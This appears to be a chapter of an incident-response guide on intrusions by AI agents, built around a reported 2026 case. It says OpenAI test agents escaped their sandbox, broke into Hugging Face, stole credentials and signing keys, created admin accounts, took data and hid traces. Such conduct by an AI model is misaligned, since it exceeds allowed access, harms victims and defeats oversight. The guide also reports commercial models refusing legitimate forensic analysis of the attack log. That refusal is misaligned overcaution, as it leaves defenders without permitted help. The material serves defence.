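When an alarm suggests that an agent is mapping the example firm's systems or copying its data, the staff on duty have to act before they know exactly what is happening. Some of the intrusions in Anthropic's 2026 cases took only a few hours, while an investigation may take weeks. The firm should therefore decide the order of its response steps in advance and give someone on every shift the authority to shut the assistant down.

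### The order of response

| Step | What the firm does | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | End its sessions and suspend its scheduled jobs | Changing a password but leaving an open session running |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel every key, token and password the agent could read | Cancelling only the ones it used |
| Block the ways out | Close outgoing connections from the affected systems | Blocking only the address the attacker last used |
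| Preserve evidence | Copy logs and disks to storage that the affected accounts cannot reach | Wiping a machine before copying it |
| Establish the loss | List what the agent read and what left | Treating a gap in the logs as proof that nothing happened |
| Rebuild | Replace affected machines and repair the way in | Restoring the flaw along with the backup |
| Notify | Tell regulators, affected people and the owners of stolen keys | Waiting until the account is complete |

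The firm should stop the agent, revoke credentials and block connections within minutes of one another, because an agent that loses one credential can switch to another. Another staff member can copy the logs at the same time. Notification comes last in the table, but the legal deadline for it may start while staff are still working out what the firm lost.

The firm can stop its own assistant by ending the session and switching off the assistant's tools at the gateway. It can't control an agent running on an attacker's computer, so it has to close the accounts and connections the agent uses, without waiting for the AI provider to ban the attacker.

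Shutting a machine down erases its memory, which may contain the intruder's programs or keys. If staff have time, they can disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and disk, and then turn it off. If an agent is still copying customer records, stopping it matters more than preserving all the evidence.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, agents running those models escaped the test environment through a supporting service and reached the internet. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them. Because they were looking for test answers, the data they took is weak evidence of what a criminal would choose. But they mapped networks, stole credentials and moved between systems much as a criminal's agents would, and Hugging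 Face recovered an unusually full record of this activity.

Hugging Face published that record on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, gives the number of actions on each day. The daily counts total 17,613 actions, which investigators sorted into about 6,280 groups.

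| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a channel for commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Quiet exploration |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking control of machines and spreading through the network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, preparing ways to return and removing traces |

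Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI dates the first leak from one of Hugging Face's production machines to 04:38 UTC on Saturday, so the 4,914 actions on Thursday and Friday were mostly preparation.

The agents got in through the software that processes datasets uploaded by users. According to OpenAI's record, they ran their first command there at 16:07 on Saturday. At 22:43, according to noze, one stolen credential gave them administrative control of several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together). The credential belonged to a shared connector that had far too much access because of an old configuration mistake. A responder who saw the first command would have had about six and a half hours to stop the agents from gaining that control.

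The agents also joined the company's private network, where they could reach 181 devices. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. By then, almost 58 hours had passed since the first leak.

### Why revoking one account is seldom enough

An intruder's agent collects credentials as it moves between systems. Suppose the agent takes over a programmer's laptop at the example firm and finds 12 keys. If three of them open servers that each store another 20, the agent could have read 72 keys. The logs may show that it used only two, but the intruder could use or sell the other 70 later. The firm has to revoke all 72, which is much easier if it already has an inventory of which systems store which keys. Staff should create the replacements on a clean machine, out of reach of any malware on the laptop.

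Even a complete list of stolen credentials may not be enough to contain an intrusion. At Hugging Face, the agents took a signing key, which a system uses to mark login tokens as genuine, and made new valid tokens. Cancelling every token already issued would not have stopped them, so the company had to replace the key, which invalidates every token signed with the old one. Replacing a signing key could log out staff and stop scheduled jobs at the example firm, so the firm should practise doing it before an emergency.

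OpenAI had a similar problem on its own network. On 5 July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, its responders found that agents had taken administrative control of an internal service that supplied software packages. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. Less than 47 hours later, agents were using it to reach the internet again. The responders had repaired the flaws they knew about, but the test systems could still reach the service, which could still reach the internet.

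On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable store. They used it to make themselves administrators, without needing any hidden program to have survived the clean-up. OpenAI's responders then removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to exchange messages.

Criminals also return to victims that have not cleaned up completely. A warning about AI agents, issued on 15 October 2026 in *Advisories* by India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, describes a financially motivated campaign in which attackers returned to such victims within days and attacked them on a larger scale.

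After a rebuild, the example firm should try the old credentials and the intruder's route to confirm that both now fail. It should also search for accounts, keys and scheduled jobs created since the earliest sign of the intrusion, which may have come well before the first alarm.

### Why the response started late

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack. According to noze, nobody gave them high enough priority or correlated them while the agents were active. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face says that a language model sorting the alerts helped find the intrusion, and that correlating several signals finally exposed it. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came after the agents had spread.

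The busiest part of the attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

OpenAI had more warning. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to the security test and found that the agents were leaving one another messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. An internal team had noticed some of the same behaviour in May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of this behaviour, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

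The responders seem to have considered the alarm explained once they knew it came from an authorised test. But an agent started by an authorised person can still depart from its instructions, so the example firm should check both who started the agent and whether it is still doing what it was told before closing an alarm.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the flagged activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The example firm could apply the same rule to its assistant with little disruption. With two independent signals, it would get about two alarms a day and so interrupt about two of its 10,000 daily sessions.

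OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for.

### Sorting the log with AI

A person reading all 17,613 actions at one minute each would need about 294 hours, or 37 eight-hour days. Hugging Face instead had AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, extract traces that others could search for, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than days.

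The investigators first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze reports that the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and that they treated analyzing an exploit the same as using it.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, so no outside company could block the requests and the stolen credentials in the log stayed inside Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so the defenders faced restrictions that the intruding agents did not. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Verified access for defenders may prevent some of these refusals, but the investigators would still have to send the log to the provider.

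The investigators also had to decode data that the agents had compressed and scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest once they could reverse the scrambling. A company that revoked only the credentials from the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the AI analysis. The example firm could estimate one by having people check a random sample. If they read 300 groups of actions that the AI had marked harmless and found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the true error rate below about 1%. A log with 6,280 such groups could still contain about 60 mistakes, so people should read everything that involves credentials or customer data.

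A log of an attack contains text that the attacker wrote, which could misdirect the model reading it. The analysis agent should therefore work from a copy of the log, without working credentials or an outside connection.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. The example firm could check one on the logs from its mapping test. If it doesn't have suitable machines, it could arrange in advance for an incident-response company to do the analysis.

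### Two accounts of the same intrusion

Hugging Face could see what happened on its own systems, while OpenAI had records of the agents' instructions, reasoning and messages. The table compares their accounts. Hugging Face's account comes from noze's summary.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 July, in OpenAI's test environment and on another company's systems | Internet access on 8 July; intrusion into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July |
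| Systems | Several clusters, and a private network with 181 devices | 41 running copies of the dataset-processing program, and clusters connected to them |
| Data | Five datasets with test solutions; an internal database, which the agents read but did not change | Four private code repositories, a 731 MB private file from a user's account, and parts of private datasets |
| Changes to source code | The agents could make changes; a review found no unauthorised ones | The agents changed a private repository and proposed the change, but it never reached the released software |

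Both accounts of the source code may be correct. OpenAI says the agents' separate copy was deleted, so a later review may have found nothing left in the repository. The 731 MB file contained material for one of the security tests, so it may be among Hugging Face's five datasets. But as noze understands it, Hugging Face's review found that the intrusion did not affect customers' or partners' data. That is hard to reconcile with a private file from a user's account, unless the company defines customer data narrowly.

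OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings about the incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes them coordinating the attack over several days on a message board. The report supports OpenAI's account of who was responsible, but it is not a forensic examination of Hugging Face's machines.

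OpenAI took a long time to connect its own findings to the breach. After Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.

At 12:03 on 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation.

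OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and 23 days after the June alert. If the companies had compared server names and stolen credentials when they first spoke, they might have done so three days sooner. The example firm should be ready to exchange such details with its suppliers and AI providers early in an investigation, over a channel the intruder cannot read.

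### What "no bulk extraction" leaves open

According to noze, Hugging Face's network records ruled out bulk extraction from the internal database. Such records usually show which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the contents of that data. A small transfer can therefore remain possible even when the records rule out a large one.

Suppose the example firm finds that its customer database sent at most five megabytes more than usual during an intrusion. A thief could not have taken all the records, which would fill 100 megabytes, but could have taken 25,000 of them. A stolen key fills only a few dozen bytes, so the firm would never detect its theft by measuring volume.

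A finding about one database also doesn't show what happened in other systems. The agents did not copy that database in bulk, but OpenAI reports that they downloaded source code and private files from Hugging Face and moved some of the data out of the company through public datasets on Hugging Face's own platform.

"No evidence" is weaker still if the logs are incomplete. It may mean that investigators checked every route data could have taken out of the network and found nothing, or that nobody recorded the traffic. The example firm should list in its report which logs it has for each system and which hours are missing.

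The firm should also distinguish the data the agent read from the data that left the firm's systems. If the firm's own assistant opened 30 customer records because of a planted email, the records may have gone no further than the assistant's session. If an attacker's agent outside the firm received the same records, they had already left by the time the agent read them. If the logs don't show whether data left, the firm should assume that anything the intruder could open may have left, then narrow the list as evidence comes in.

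### Whom to notify, and when

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A report made after 72 hours must explain the delay. If the breach is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell them as well.

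The 72 hours include weekends. If the example firm confirmed a breach at 18:00 on a Friday, it would have to report it by 18:00 on Monday, probably before it knew how many customers the breach affected. The GDPR allows for this by letting organisations supply the information in stages.

Regulators can also be slow to communicate their own breaches. apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, learned in April 2025 that it had sent personal documents to the wrong person but did not officially communicate the breach until September, 160 days later.

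On 14 September 2026, the AEPD announced the first breach notification it had received in which an AI agent had reportedly carried out the attack. The announcement, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, says the agent searched general files for weaknesses and logged in. The agent then reportedly found a flaw in an application on its own, changed personal data and opened invoices.

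The AEPD cautions that this information comes from the affected organisation and still needs analysis, and that one notification does not establish a trend. The agency reports receiving 518 breach notifications in June 2026. Some of those may also have involved agents without the victims knowing.

The Spanish agent changed data as well as reading it, and the GDPR's definition of a breach covers unauthorised changes. A firm in this position has to check whether its records are still correct. If an intruder had altered the bank details on a supplier's record, for example, the firm might pay the thief weeks after closing the incident. It can compare current records with a backup from before the intrusion, but restoring the backup would erase legitimate changes made since.

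An organisation may learn of a breach only from someone else. According to CERT-In's warning, several AI providers disclosed that their models had reached live systems at Indian organisations during research and testing. The models used exposed credentials to read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations had detected it. CERT-In found other cases through its own searches and forensic work. Its sample leaves out organisations that detected an agent and dealt with it themselves, so it can't show how often victims fail to notice.

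A call from an AI provider may also start a legal deadline for reporting a breach. European regulators consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they expect it to investigate a credible warning promptly. In India, CERT-In can require organisations to report incidents such as unauthorised access, according to the law firm JSA (2026).

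The owners of stolen keys need to know as soon as possible, often before the regulator does, so that they can cancel the keys. OpenAI says its agents obtained dozens of keys for other companies' services from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly three days after the agents' last action, while it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. As a precaution, it advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, which they could do before the investigation finished.
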